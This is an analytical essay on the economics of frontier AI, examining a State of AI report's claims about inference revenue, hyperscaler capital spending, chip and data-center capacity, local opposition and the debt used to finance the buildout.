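| 3 | $8 billion | $16 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model brings in twice what it cost to train, and the developer has growing losses only because it spends more on training each year. If it instead spent $4 billion on training in year 3, as it did in year 2, it would make a profit of $4 billion.

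The objection to this view is that the developer can't safely stop training. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by about two thirds in the first quarter after its debut, so a company that stopped training would soon have to charge much less for its model. The earnings in year 3 also depend on customers still wanting the second model after competitors have released theirs. If they leave after six months, the model earns only $4 billion and the project breaks even.

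Anthropic's prospectus supports the pessimists. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company plans to have AI increasingly improve AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Money that a company must spend every year to keep its customers is an ordinary running cost, even if it pays for a new model each time.

A model needs training only once, but a business that charges frontier prices has to keep training new ones. The optimists can still be right about profits if revenue grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier, as it has at Anthropic. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing, including training, was 4.3 times as high. Per dollar of revenue, that spending fell from $1.72 to 57 cents. The company also generated $6.6 billion of cash from its operations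 over those nine months, so customers were covering the cost of training, at least for now.

OpenAI has not reached that point. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue grew by about $3.3 billion and its costs, excluding share-based pay, grew by about $4.1 billion. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09, but its total loss grew. It is hard to call training a temporary burden for OpenAI while its costs are growing by more than its revenue.

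### Competition from open-weight models

A company can avoid the cost of training by running models trained by others. Independent inference providers such as Fireworks sell access to open-weight models from Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. These providers are the clearest example of companies that depend on inference for their income.

Inference providers save on training when they serve a model that their competitors also have, but they can't charge much extra for it. The number of providers on OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026, and several often compete to serve the same model through the same connection. Customers can switch easily, so the price tends toward the unit cost of an efficient provider. A provider that batches requests well and keeps its chips busy can still earn a decent profit, but one with costs of $1.04 per million tokens can't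 survive for long against one with costs of $0.42.

In late November 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received about 25% of the spending. At those shares, if customers spent $100 on 100 million tokens, they would pay about $0.32 per million for open-weight models and $3.41 per million for closed ones.

Spending on closed models has grown a great deal, even though they seem to have lost the market as measured by tokens. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 8.4-fold, so closed models' sales there would have grown about sixfold between early January and late November even if they had received every dollar spent in January. Customers seem to have given the cheaper models a huge amount of extra work while also spending more on the expensive ones, although closed models might have grown faster without the competition. OpenRouter's customers choose it partly because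 it makes switching between models easy, so open-weight models probably have a smaller share elsewhere.

Open-weight developers may not collect even the smaller sum. When Fireworks serves Moonshot's Kimi K3, the customer pays Fireworks, and Moonshot's share depends on the license. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, even counting revenue from their consumer apps, cloud services and licensing. Training free models still costs money, so independent providers depend on companies that release them out of generosity or strategy and may one day stop.

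Application makers have more to gain. Sacra reports that Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot, which gives Cursor more control over its inference costs. In the earlier example, if the maker of the contract tool cut its token bill from $60 to $20 and still charged the law firm $100, it would keep $80 instead of $40. Competition from other application makers would probably force it to pass some of the extra $40 on to customers, but little would go to the developer of the closed model it had stopped using.

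The threat to switch also gives application makers some protection against suppliers that enter their market. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Anthropic lost revenue, but Spellbook still had to compete with the new product.

An efficient company can survive by serving inference, as Benaich suggests, but so far most of the money has gone to companies that own something scarce. The two groups he describes also overlap, because the frontier labs are the largest sellers of inference by revenue.

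### The fall in software shares

Investors reacted to the same competition early in 2026 by trying to guess which existing software companies would lose customers to agents. Software shares lost nearly $285 billion in value in two weeks of February. Investors nicknamed the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", which means software sold by subscription. Benaich attributes the panic to Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and its add-ons for legal, financial and marketing tasks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model later set off similar fears about cybersecurity companies and further losses, but software shares then recovered sharply.

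Share prices can move this much before a company loses any customers because they depend on profits many years ahead. A simple formula for a company's value is P ÷ (r − g), where P is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the yearly profit growth they expect forever. With a profit of $1 billion, a required return of 10% and growth of 6%, the company is worth $25 billion. If investors decide that agents will reduce its growth to 4%, its value falls by a third, to $16.7 billion, even though next year's profit is the same. The value can recover just as quickly if investors change their minds.

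Benaich lists possibilities that investors have to weigh. Agents might weaken an established company's power to set prices, expand its market, or help a competitor replace it. A company with valuable data might also become more useful to its customers by letting agents work with that data. For example, a business that sells one license per employee would sell fewer if agents let its customers employ fewer people, while one that charges for each completed task could sell more.

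Benaich thought the fears about cybersecurity were "silly", because AI that can attack computer systems increases the demand for defense. The argument is reasonable and consistent with the recovery in share prices, but the recovery shows only that investors became more hopeful. It is no better evidence of future revenue than the fall was.

Software companies may become less profitable even if they keep their customers. Traditional software costs little to serve once it is built. If a $100 subscription costs $20 to provide, the gross margin is 80%. Adding an agent that uses $25 of inference lowers the margin to 55%, unless the company raises its price. An established software company could report growing sales from AI while a larger share of each sale goes to the companies that supply its models and computing.

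## Spending on chips and data centers, and the limits on building

Benaich's fourth premise is that meeting the demand for inference takes extraordinary investment. His main evidence is that four US hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet) expect about $733 billion in capital expenditure (capex) in 2026. The figure matches what the companies told investors, but it includes spending on things other than AI and is a poor guide to how much inference the new equipment can handle.

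### Capital spending by company

Large companies give investors a forecast of the year's capex, called guidance, and revise it when they report results each quarter. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists the guidance for 2026 at three dates, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January | July | Midpoint in July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 200 | 195–205 |
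| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 137.5 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 732.5 | 720–740 |

The July midpoints add up to $732.5 billion, which almost certainly explains Benaich's figure. By the end of October, their total had fallen to $730 billion. Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

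The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026), so $733 billion would be an increase of 79%. Fitzgerald calculates that they already spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Over $210 billion of that came in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. To reach their guidance, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December, about as much as they spent in the third quarter.

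Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $11 billion less on capex in the third quarter than analysts expected, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*, a Chinese news roundup. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion and Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash, both more than double the amounts a year earlier. Alphabet kept its guidance for 2026 and expects capex to rise significantly in 2027, so at least its part of the shortfall looks like a delay.

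Higher capex does not always buy more computing. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and memory makes up most of the component cost of an AI chip. If a company spends $25 billion of a $100 billion budget on memory and the price of memory doubles, it needs $125 billion to buy the same equipment. Some of the increase in guidance between January and July probably covered higher prices, though the companies' totals don't show how much was due to prices and how much to buying more equipment.

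### Commitments and leases

Capex figures cover one year, while the much larger totals in the news usually describe what companies have promised to spend over many years. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of such commitments by the four hyperscalers and Oracle. The $3 trillion covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

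*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031. That is more than five times Alphabet's capex for 2026, but the company doesn't have to pay it all soon.

An invented example shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a company makes three deals in 2026:

| Deal | Capex in 2026 | Commitments at the end of 2026 |
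|---|---|---|
| Buys $10 billion of chips and receives them | $10 billion | – |
| Orders $10 billion of chips for 2027 | – | $10 billion |
| Signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, starting in 2027 | – | $15 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $25 billion |

The company spent $10 billion in 2026. When the second batch of chips arrives in 2027, its cost will move from commitments to capex, so adding the 2026 commitments to the 2027 capex would count those chips twice.

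Leases can also lead to double counting between companies. When a hyperscaler rents a data center full of chips from a neocloud, the neocloud records the chips as capex and the hyperscaler records a commitment to pay rent, so adding the two counts the same chips twice. BNEF's total of more than $100 billion for such leases suggests that the overlap is not small. The $733 billion, by contrast, can leave out equipment that the four companies rent. Some companies, however, count certain long leases as capex when the lease begins, although they will pay for them over many years.

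### How much of the money pays for inference

The four companies' capex also pays for warehouses, offices and computers unrelated to AI. The research firm Dell'Oro estimates that the four largest US cloud providers spent over $340 billion on data centers in 2025 (Lightwave, *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated*). If these are the same four companies, data centers accounted for about 83% of their capex that year. AI's share would be lower, because data centers also run websites, databases and ordinary business software.

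Goldman Sachs points out that US hyperscalers' capex is a flawed measure of AI investment. It includes projects unrelated to AI and spending outside the United States, and it leaves out private companies and companies based in other countries. After adjusting for these problems, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related investment in 2026 will reach $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Benaich's figure therefore probably overstates the four companies' AI investment and understates the worldwide total.

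The share of spending that goes to inference is much harder to find. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports the two-thirds figure from Positron AI, which sells inference servers and benefits if customers believe that inference dominates. The figure also measures workloads rather than spending, and one training run can cost as much as a huge number of small inference jobs.

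AI developers may use a smaller share of their computing for inference. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to something other than inference or training runs, presumably research experiments. Agents have become far more popular since then, so that split is probably out of date. OpenAI is also only one customer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing serves users other than the top labs. Meta, for instance, needs computing for its large advertising business.

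A company may not know how much of its equipment will be used for inference when it orders it. It can use many AI chips for inference during the day and for training or research at night, then shift more of their time to inference if it gains customers.

If data centers take 83% of the $733 billion and inference takes two thirds of that, inference would account for about $400 billion. This rough estimate counts every data center as an AI data center and relies on a chip seller's figure, so it could easily be too high. Still, $400 billion is about what the four companies spent on everything in 2025, and even half that would be a very large investment.

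### What a gigawatt measures

Companies often keep their chip counts secret and describe their data centers by how much power they can draw, measured in gigawatts (billions of watts). A data center that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. The world's AI data centers had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compares this to New York state's peak demand.

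The number of chips that a site can run is roughly:

site power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

Power per chip includes the chip's share of its server and network equipment. Overhead covers cooling and losses in the electrical system. If each chip needs 1,600 watts and the overhead factor is 1.25, a one-gigawatt site can run 500,000 chips. Some companies would quote the power of the whole site, 1 gigawatt, and others only the power that reaches the computers, 0.8 gigawatts.

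Epoch AI describes an Amazon data center at New Carlisle that serves Anthropic. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, cost $35 billion and provides as much computing as roughly 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, used here as a unit of comparison. That works out to about 1,600 watts and $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing.

A gigawatt supports more computing as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold each year. Each watt therefore supplied about a third more computing than the year before.

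The improvement can be much larger for agents. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 when both use the DeepSeek V4 Pro model. This is a manufacturer's best result under particular speed requirements, so a typical customer should expect a smaller gain. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a gigawatt of old chips and a gigawatt of new ones as equal inference capacity.

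Benaich measures the growth of neoclouds in gigawatts. CoreWeave reported 1.5 gigawatts of active power, meaning power already serving computers, at the end of June. Its contracted power, which includes active power and everything else it has secured, reached 4.2 gigawatts by August 11.

About 2.7 of CoreWeave's 4.2 gigawatts of contracted power had yet to start running and so couldn't serve customers. This figure is approximate because the contracted and active totals are from dates six weeks apart. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping that capacity would take about $103 billion, some of which landlords might pay. An investor who valued CoreWeave as if all its contracted power were active would be assuming almost three times the working capacity it had.

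### Counting chips in known data centers

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI research papers mention each kind of chip. It also lists NVIDIA chips in known data centers as of July 1, 2026, based on company filings, public disclosures, supercomputer rankings and specialist publications.

The index assigns chips to the company that owns or operates them. If a developer rents 10,000 chips from CoreWeave, they count once, under CoreWeave. It counts each graphics processor (GPU, the usual type of AI chip) separately, so a rack of 72 counts as 72. It also separates working chips from those that operators are still installing or have only announced. Its main totals cover NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell generation:

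| Type of chip | Deployed | Being installed | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 460,904 | 1,328 | – |
| Blackwell sold separately | 20,024 | – | at least 50,000 |
| Blackwell combined with NVIDIA's Grace processor | 100,128 | 308,640 | 1.66 million |

The Hopper total of 460,904 is less precise than it looks because many of the largest private counts are estimates, although governments publish exact counts for their supercomputers. The Colossus 1 data center, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, contributes 200,000 chips, or 43% of the total, and Tesla contributes roughly 66,000. A 10% error at Colossus 1 alone would change the total by 20,000.

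The index also leaves out many chips, which is a much bigger problem. NVIDIA has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the index includes only about 12% of them. Many of the rest are probably in large cloud companies' data centers, since Air Street does not estimate figures that those companies keep private.

The gap is wider for the combined Grace-Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that NVIDIA has sold about 3.4 million of them, 1.9 million in GB200 systems and 1.5 million in GB300 systems. The index lists about 2.07 million, even with every announced project included. Air Street Press notes that just under 5% of its Grace-Blackwell pipeline is deployed. This figure covers only the projects on its list, so it does not mean that 95% of the world's Grace-Blackwell chips are unused.

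The chip list also leaves out other manufacturers. NVIDIA supplies just over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. The index's count of research papers includes those companies but overstates NVIDIA's share, at 91% of mentions. Mentions of Google's own AI chips are on course to fall 7% in 2026. Yet Broadcom, which produces those chips for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in its third quarter as in its second, according to Epoch AI. University researchers choose different hardware from companies that serve millions of customers, and Air Street warns that the papers are a poor measure of private use.

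The index also adds up the computing capacity that AI developers have contracted in deals that disclose gigawatts. OpenAI's total is 26 gigawatts: 10 of NVIDIA systems, 6 of AMD chips and 10 of custom chips from Broadcom. Anthropic's total is 6 gigawatts, including 1 from NVIDIA. OpenAI's total nearly matches the 29.6 gigawatts that all AI data centers had in 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping OpenAI's 26 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion.

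Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Broadcom's custom chip, for example, had not shipped in large numbers when the index came out. Anthropic's total is too low to compare the two companies fairly, because many of its agreements with Amazon and Google don't disclose gigawatts. Adding these totals to CoreWeave's could also count the same capacity twice. If OpenAI orders a gigawatt of NVIDIA systems and CoreWeave secures a gigawatt of power to run them, both contracts may be for the same future data center.

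### How fast inference capacity is growing

Chip sales give a more complete picture than a list of known sites. According to Stewart, the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. The researchers see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

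Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Li calculates the higher figure in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. The figures differ because the index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. A chip with faster memory can score higher even if its arithmetic is no faster.

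Agent capacity grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is believable because memory bandwidth has grown at a rate much closer to that of agent capacity than to that of arithmetic. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's newsletter, also from Stewart, reports that the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year.

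These estimates complicate the fourth premise. The four hyperscalers are increasing their capex by 79% in 2026, but inference capacity is growing much faster because each new chip does more. Demand can therefore grow a great deal without equal growth in spending. Even if companies bought the same number of chips as the year before, the new chips would add more capacity than the previous year's did.

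Token use on OpenRouter grew about 46-fold in a year. If the whole market had grown that much on 4.6 times the computing capacity, each token would have needed only a tenth as much capacity as before. Caching, smaller models and busier chips can greatly reduce the capacity needed per token, but a tenfold reduction across the market seems unlikely, so OpenRouter probably grew much faster than everyone else.

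There are signs that supply is short. Microsoft is waiting for capacity from other companies, and Anthropic paid a premium for computing on short notice in the third quarter. This evidence supports Benaich's premise better than the capex total does, because capex depends on forecasts that may be wrong, while Anthropic paid extra for computing it needed almost immediately.

### How many agents the chips could run

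In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how much work this hardware could do. They start with high-bandwidth memory because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. They project memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many GB300 chips those shipments could equip. Each GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so a billion gigabytes would be enough for roughly 3.5 million chips.

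They then multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex. This gives about 30 million to 170 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, according to Stewart.

Li and Bye compare agents with people by counting working hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as an employee with a 40-hour week. The agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information).

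The estimate depends heavily on the model. Stewart estimates that the chips could run 30 million to 60 million agents using Claude Fable 5, but 1.9 billion, at least 30 times as many, using the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hardware that would produce a glut of computing if customers settled for DeepSeek could fall short if they insist on the strongest model for every job.

The estimates are maximums because they assume that all the hardware runs agents all the time, leaving none for training, research or other AI products. If 40% of the chips ran agents and were busy half the time, the average number of frontier agents working at once would fall to between 6 million and 34 million. Together, they would still work as many hours as 25 million to 143 million employees.

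The finished hardware will also arrive later than the memory. After a supplier ships memory in December 2027, others still have to assemble the chips, install them and connect the data center to power. Li and Bye acknowledge that construction could cause delays.

Hours are also a weak measure of work, because an agent may finish a person's day of work in ten minutes or spend a whole day on the wrong thing. Most companies don't have enough useful tasks to keep an assistant busy around the clock. Li and Bye consider demand the key uncertainty and warn that the growing supply could leave a glut of agents. Their estimate supports the claim that the investment is vast, but it doesn't show that customers will need all the capacity being built.

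### The comparison with Europe

Benaich contrasts the $733 billion with the European Union's initial contribution of €1 billion to a program of large AI data centers, which it calls gigafactories. The American figure is several hundred times as large, but he warns that the two figures measure different things and that the program is only part of European investment.

The American figure covers one year of private companies' spending on everything they build worldwide, while the European figure is only the first part of the public money for a single program. The whole plan is meant to raise up to €10 billion from public sources and at least €20 billion from private ones. That €30 billion would be around 5% of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026, so the gap is still wide, but the initial €1 billion greatly exaggerates it. The plan is also a target, whereas the American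 companies have already spent most of their money.

Some of the $733 billion will pay for data centers in Europe, since the hyperscalers operate there. The location of the chips is a better measure of how much computing each region has. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Stewart. The rest of the world, including Europe, has received the remaining 18%, so the United States has received at least four times as much as Europe.

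Individual sites show a similar difference. The Compute Index lists 23,536 chips in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, 13,800 at a French data center owned by the AI developer Mistral, and 10,000 at a Deutsche Telekom site in Munich. Together, the three sites have less than a quarter as many chips as Colossus 1, although some of their chips are newer.

Benaich uses the comparison mainly to argue that American hyperscalers can draw huge sums from their own balance sheets, while Europe has to combine public and private commitments. That description is fair, though Alphabet's capex now exceeds the cash its business generates. But the difference doesn't mean Europe's governments should try to match the hyperscalers' spending, because much of it serves customers outside the United States.

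### Power, land and construction

To open a data center, a developer needs land, a building permit, a connection to the electricity grid, cooling equipment and customers, as well as money and chips. Air Street Press argues that the main constraint has moved from chips to these other requirements, but Li and Bye treat memory as the limit on how many chips manufacturers can make. Both can be right, since a memory shortage limits the world's total supply of chips, while a missing grid connection delays a particular site.

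Factory-built data centers could shorten construction. Knight reports Positron's claim that an operator using modular buildings can go "from land and power to tokens" in 90 to 120 days. That count starts once the operator has a site and electricity, and faster construction does not help win approval from a town council or a power company.

A delay can be expensive even if the project eventually opens. Suppose a company receives $10 billion of chips and then waits six months for power. If the chips would have been useful for five years, the company has lost a tenth of their working life, or about $1 billion of their value. The loss may be greater because the chips sit idle when they are newest. Companies can avoid some of this loss by sending the chips to another site that has spare power.

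### Local opposition

Residents can stop a project that has both funding and electricity. Benaich cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. Opposition to data centers was higher even though people have worried about living near nuclear plants for decades and most had little reason to think about data centers until recently. A nuclear plant supplies electricity, while a data center uses a great deal of it and may compete with residents for it.

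The national poll suggests that developers will have fewer easy choices of site, but its 71% figure doesn't show what share of projects will fail. A developer needs permission in a particular place, and can look for one where residents want the tax revenue or already live near industrial buildings. People who oppose a project in a survey also don't necessarily attend a planning meeting about it.

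Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026, with nearly $68 billion of planned investment, or an average of $1.5 billion each. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $68 billion would build and equip about 1.8 gigawatts. The projects could represent more capacity if some of the announced budgets cover the buildings but not the chips.

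The $68 billion total is difficult to interpret because Benaich's essay doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones. If a town blocks a project, the developer has to abandon or move it, but a project that a court delays for three months may still go ahead in the same town. The lasting effect therefore depends on how much of the total was blocked.

Even a blocked project doesn't necessarily reduce the country's total capacity, because the developer may build in the next county instead, perhaps at a higher cost. Adding up quarterly figures could also exaggerate the effect, since a project delayed by a long dispute might be counted in more than one quarter.

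Benaich concludes that local consent is "already determining which projects can proceed." The Data Center Watch figures support this for individual projects, but they do not show that opposition has slowed the national buildup, and the four hyperscalers are still on course to meet their spending guidance. The full effect of opposition would not yet appear in 2026 figures for capex, chips or active power, because many of the projects that residents are fighting now would not add capacity until 2027 or later.

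The previous State of AI Report forecast that a wave of opposition to data centers in the United States would affect the November 2026 elections. In October, Benaich graded the forecast as partly correct because the opposition had arrived but its effect on the elections was not yet known. That grade was reasonable before the vote. Calling the forecast fully correct would require evidence that the issue changed a result. A close local race between candidates who disagreed about a particular data center would be a better test than the national results, which depended on many other issues.

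## Whether revenue can repay the investment

Benaich's four premises describe a large market and a large investment, but data center investors also have to believe that the market will repay them. On moderate assumptions, the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending alone has to bring in about $168 billion a year over the life of the equipment. Rental prices for AI chips in mid-2026 were high enough to cover costs of that order, and much of the dispute over an AI bubble is about how long they will stay that high.

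### From cash to debt

For years the largest technology companies paid for their data centers mostly out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its day-to-day costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex, and it can repay debt or go to shareholders. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that capex by the four hyperscalers and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Capex should exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, be more than the five companies' operating cash flow.

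Alphabet has already reached that point. Its free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter and −$9.1 billion in the third, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company spent $121 on capex for every $100 of operating cash in the third quarter.

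Alphabet could report a profit in the same quarter because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life when they calculate profit. If a company pays $10 billion for chips that should last five years, its cash flow falls by $10 billion at once, but its profit falls by only $2 billion a year. While spending is growing fast, profit looks much better than cash flow, and the profit figure is accurate only if the chips last as long as expected.

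Alphabet covered the gap by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo. Gerut reports that it raised $84.8 billion in equity in June. Alphabet expects capex of about $300 billion in 2027. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, and its shares fell 7% in a day. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities.

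Borrowing has grown even faster than capex. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the business school, reports that the hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. He estimates the debt behind AI infrastructure as follows:

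| Kind of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520 billion |
| Loans for particular data centers and other projects | $250 billion |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) | $200 billion |
| Securities backed by infrastructure and other assets | $60 billion |
| Specialist computing companies' loans secured on chips and other assets | $35 billion |
| Total | about $1.1 trillion |

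The private credit figure is Hepp's own estimate, because those lenders disclose little.

### Leases and take-or-pay contracts

The debt total leaves out rent. The rating agency S&P has identified about $675 billion of leases that the hyperscalers have signed but that have not yet begun. A landlord can borrow the cost of construction against such a lease if the lender trusts the tenant to pay.

Lenders like take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses any. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that these contracts can support project finance, in which lenders rely on the income of one project. If the project fails, they can usually claim its assets and contracts but not the rest of the developer's business.

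Meta's Hyperion data center is the best-known example. According to the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, about 90% of the project's cost. Meta will be the only tenant, under five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049.

Meta can leave at the end of any lease, but if the property then sells for less than a guaranteed value, Meta has to pay the lenders the difference. Meta therefore keeps much of the risk, although neither the future leases nor the guarantee appears on its balance sheet. The venture pays 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion to the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it like a software company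 and would pay less for its shares if it looked like an infrastructure builder.

Large bond sales like Hyperion's have also eased worries about many data center loans coming due at about the same time. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that long bonds have pushed that date back, but warns that chips can still lose their value before their leases end.

### NVIDIA's lending partnership

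On August 10, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would work with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Benaich writes that NVIDIA is "cementing its role" as the "central bank for AI".

In the deals Fortune (2026) describes, a special-purpose company, set up for a single transaction, would borrow from investors and lease computing equipment to one of NVIDIA's customers, whose rent would repay the debt. The equipment would be the collateral, so if the customer stopped paying, the lenders could have it leased to someone else. One such company could borrow tens of billions of dollars at a time.

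Most of the $500 billion is still a plan. The agreements are memorandums of understanding that set no schedule and no amount for each firm, according to *Nvidia Wants Wall Street to Underwrite GPUs Like Toll Roads* (2026), an article from State of AI, a news site unconnected with Benaich's report. NVIDIA describes the figure as the total the financing platforms are designed to raise over time.

NVIDIA may also promise to cover some of the loss, up to 25% of a project, if equipment is worth less than expected. If every project received the maximum, NVIDIA's exposure on $500 billion would be $125 billion.

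NVIDIA is closer to a carmaker that arranges loans for its buyers and promises the bank a minimum resale price than to a central bank. For a lender, the most important difference is that NVIDIA can't create money to lend in a panic, when everybody else has stopped. A collapse in demand for AI would also cut NVIDIA's income just as its guarantees came due.

### How Anthropic financed its chips

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test whether a shortage of finance will limit AI computing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

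About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A special-purpose company buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they are never owed much more than they have collateral for. The debt has three parts:

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
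| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, will cover up to a reported $29 billion of the A1 and A2 lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying and the sale of the chips does not raise enough to repay them. The B lenders have no guarantee and are repaid last, so they charge an interest rate 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders do.

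The data centers that will house the chips are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent it and supply it to Anthropic, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. Lenders to one site, Lake Mariner, still charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of real risks, such as construction delays.

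If Anthropic's rent repays the whole $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years, at an average interest rate of about 6%, the rent comes to $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of the company's revenue when it announced the plan, but about a tenth of its $81 billion run rate in October 2026. The lenders took a large risk that has worked out well so far.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier AI. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both could be right, since Anthropic had backing from Google and Broadcom, with only 13% of the money for its chips coming without a guarantee, while a small neocloud may have no backer.

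Epoch AI's study shows that investors will lend, but not that they will be repaid. The guarantees might also fail when lenders need them. Chicago Booth points out that Broadcom's credit depends on selling AI chips. If several labs stopped paying rent because demand had fallen, Broadcom's sales would probably be falling too, and lenders would be trying to sell large numbers of used chips at the same time.

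### The circular-financing objection

Critics of these deals argue that suppliers are funding their own customers, which makes demand look stronger than it is. NVIDIA committed more than $40 billion to equity investments in AI companies in 2026, including $30 billion in OpenAI, according to Inshorts' *NVIDIA committed $40-bn to equity AI deals this year* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. In a $6.3 billion deal in 2025, NVIDIA also agreed to buy, through early 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. SiliconANGLE relays a report that NVIDIA discussed supporting $250 billion of leases and debt for OpenAI's planned data center in Ohio, but neither company has confirmed a deal.

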